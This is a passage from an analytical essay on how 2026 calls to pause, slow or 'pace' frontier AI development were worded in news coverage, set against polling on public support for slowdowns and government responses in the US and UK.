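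Axios' wording fits the plan's middle years of slower progress, and Semafor's fits the pauses at the beginning and end, though one pause is much shorter than a couple of years and the other is longer. The authors had encouraged Axios' wording by recommending a "verified slowdown".

The articles differ more in what they say about growth. Reed wrote in Semafor that the plan allows more than enough AI progress for "unprecedented economic growth", and wondered whether a more optimistic message would sell it better. Kokotajlo answered that the authors were aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and would probably annoy many people through "clumsy framing". Axios didn't mention that the economy would grow. Someone who read only the Semafor article and someone who read only the Axios article could form opposite ideas of life under Plan A.

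### September's calls for a slowdown

Amodei used "pace" in the title of his September essay, but he also wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. Most headlines used some form of "slow". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted an "immediate slowdown". AFP presented the three men as allies in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

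Altman and Musk agreed to different things. Altman said that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which doesn't commit his company to anything. Mowshowitz had noticed in July that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the employees' letter.

The boldest wording, that Anthropic and OpenAI "Are Slowing Down AI Progress", is in the page title of Cheng (2026), *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. It had some basis, because OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its model Astra over cybersecurity concerns. But the only step Anthropic took immediately was to admit evaluators, and observing research doesn't slow it.

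AFP also wrote that Anthropic had called in June for companies "to slow or suspend development". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had asked for a verifiable way to pause. AFP therefore reported preparation for a possible pause as a call for one. This is a clearer distortion than the headlines about the July letter, although it is only one sentence of AFP's report.

Some critics questioned the motive more than the wording. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A gentler word wouldn't answer that objection and might make suspicious readers more suspicious.

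### Whether people think AI is moving too fast

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults believed AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The figures come from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

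Earlier polls included similar questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* comes from a survey in February 2026. YouGov (2026) ran its poll in May, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) includes a survey from 2023.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI*, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 3% | 19% |
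| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | not given | 2% | not given |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not given |

Concern has probably grown since 2023, but the polls don't show a steady rise. They used different samples and wording, and some recorded many undecided people. Excluding them raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75%. AP-NORC interviewed people about two weeks after the wave of September headlines, and its figure was only one point higher than Pew's, which is weak evidence that the headlines changed many minds.

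Answers also depend on the exact subject of the question. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. Someone annoyed by chatbots at work could agree with that and have no opinion about frontier research. None of these questions covered how fast people expected AI to improve, so the answers don't show whether they wanted a relative slowdown or an absolute one.

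### What people would do about it

Support for action depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* used a seven-point scale between slowing development and speeding it up. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* asked about a pause "until stronger regulations are in place" and offered no other policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked people to rate several approaches separately. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between two options at a time.

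| Survey of Americans | What people could support | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024, 1,000 adults | Slowing down or speeding up | 47% leaned towards slowing | 24% leaned towards speeding up |
| Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Slow, heavily regulated development | nearly three-quarters | not given |
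| The same survey | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | just under two-thirds | not given |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same survey | A temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |

The last two rows concern a ban on companies building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which most people in this debate would call a pause. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, with 63% in favor, but only 21% preferred it to safety standards, which won by 45 points. Campaigners and opponents could each truthfully report the percentage that suits them as the level of support for a ban.

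When a survey question offers a pause as the only option, people who just want someone to do something may say yes to it. The Future of Life Institute's survey shows how easily this can happen. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was the most popular approach among them, so some must have supported both.

Similarly, in the 2023 survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI*, only 49% said AI development was too fast, but 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." Some people may want regulation for other reasons and accept that it slows progress. Others may tend to agree with any statement a survey gives them. The September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* did distinguish between slowing AI development and stopping it, and found that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it.

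### The missing experiment

To test whether a policy loses support when it is called a "pause" instead of "pacing", a pollster would have to describe the same policy to randomly chosen groups and change only its name. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for "pause", "slow" and "regulate", let alone for "pacing" or "speed limit".

In the closest test, soon after the 2023 letter, YouGov randomly gave people no introduction, the supporters' argument, or arguments from both sides before asking about a six-month pause. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively. The introduction hardly mattered, but every version used the word "pause", so the poll didn't test the word itself. A separate survey with more neutral wording estimated support at 51%, and an informal online survey of 1,484 people found more opponents than supporters of a pause on further AI development. The surveys also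 used different samples, so their results can't show how much of the gap the wording caused.

In a later experiment, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than human extinction does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another experiment, asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, which randomly varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether they were national or international. Neither study compared different names for a slowdown.

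The missing experiment would be fairly cheap, but it would need a large sample, because

margin of error for the difference between two groups = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share who support the policy and *n* is the number of people in each group. If about 60% support it and each group has 1,000 people, the margin is just over 4 percentage points. A difference as small as YouGov's could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 people per group, or 8,000 to compare four words.

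Such a survey could describe, for example, a 90-day waiting period and call it a pause, a slowdown, a pacing measure or a speed limit. It should also ask people how fast they expect AI to improve under the rule. "Speed limit" might also mislead them, since a speed limit on a road sets a maximum speed, while a waiting period sets no maximum rate of progress.

### What governments have said and done

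The US president rejected the September proposals within two days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he said whoever wins with AI wins. In NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he blames "negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, adds that Chinese state media called the same proposals an American strategy to contain China, while European governments said halting AI was not an option.

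The Europeans were rejecting a halt, which Amodei also opposes, so a clearer word might have helped with them. It wouldn't have helped much with Trump, who worries that China will gain an advantage, because that objection applies to slower progress under any name. The Chinese suspicion also had some basis, since Anthropic's head of public policy followed the essay with a call to block sales of the most advanced chips to "adversarial nations like China".

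Trump's argument about China may matter less to voters than to him. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

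His administration had nevertheless held back some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during the summer. In early August it set up a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models. These measures did not limit research inside the companies, but they did delay products, which is more than the July letter asked for. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress in September as divided and inactive, and thought major AI safety laws were unlikely before a serious incident.

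The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used different language on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he says self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations".

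Burnham wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. That list doesn't include a limit on the rate of progress, but a country that took the principle literally might have to stop a company from building a system nobody could control.

"Control" is popular. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But respondents didn't have to weigh control against anything else they wanted. The second statement describes a very strict policy, possibly stricter than any waiting period, yet it drew more support than any question here that mentioned a pause. This suggests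 that the stated reason for a limit may matter more than its name, though the surveys weren't designed to test that.

### Restraint without action, and speed that sounds slow

Sinofsky's complaint that the companies "could just stop" suggests that the word "pacing" may make inaction sound like restraint. This was partly true in July. Two companies received credit for supporting pacing when they had promised only to help develop ways of doing it. But the signatories admitted that they were asking for tools, and preparing for a slowdown is useful work.

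The meaning of "pace" then changed. OpenAI's July statement described pacing AI as a future need. In September, Altman said "we need to pace the frontier", and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after a security incident. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed a training run and adopted its 14-day wait. These are actions, though small ones, and the incidents may have prompted them more than the letter did. Three questions help in judging a company's promise to pace itself: what will it do differently, when will it start, and who can check? The first two have clear answers for Anthropic's wait, but none of the three did for OpenAI's July endorsement.

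"Slowdown" has the opposite problem, because it can make a very fast programme sound like stagnation. Few people would guess from the word that Plan A's economy nearly doubles every year. There is no sign in the polls that the word puts ordinary Americans off, since many want AI to slow down. It is more likely to alienate investors and politicians who care most about growth.

The public could be misled in the other direction. Someone who thinks AI is changing life too quickly might support Plan A because its authors call it a slowdown, and then be shocked by how fast everything changed. Amodei guarded against this by adding that "progress will still seem fast" right after calling for slower progress. Berkowitz, AFP and Cheng all quoted that sentence, so reporters will pass on a qualification if it is short enough.
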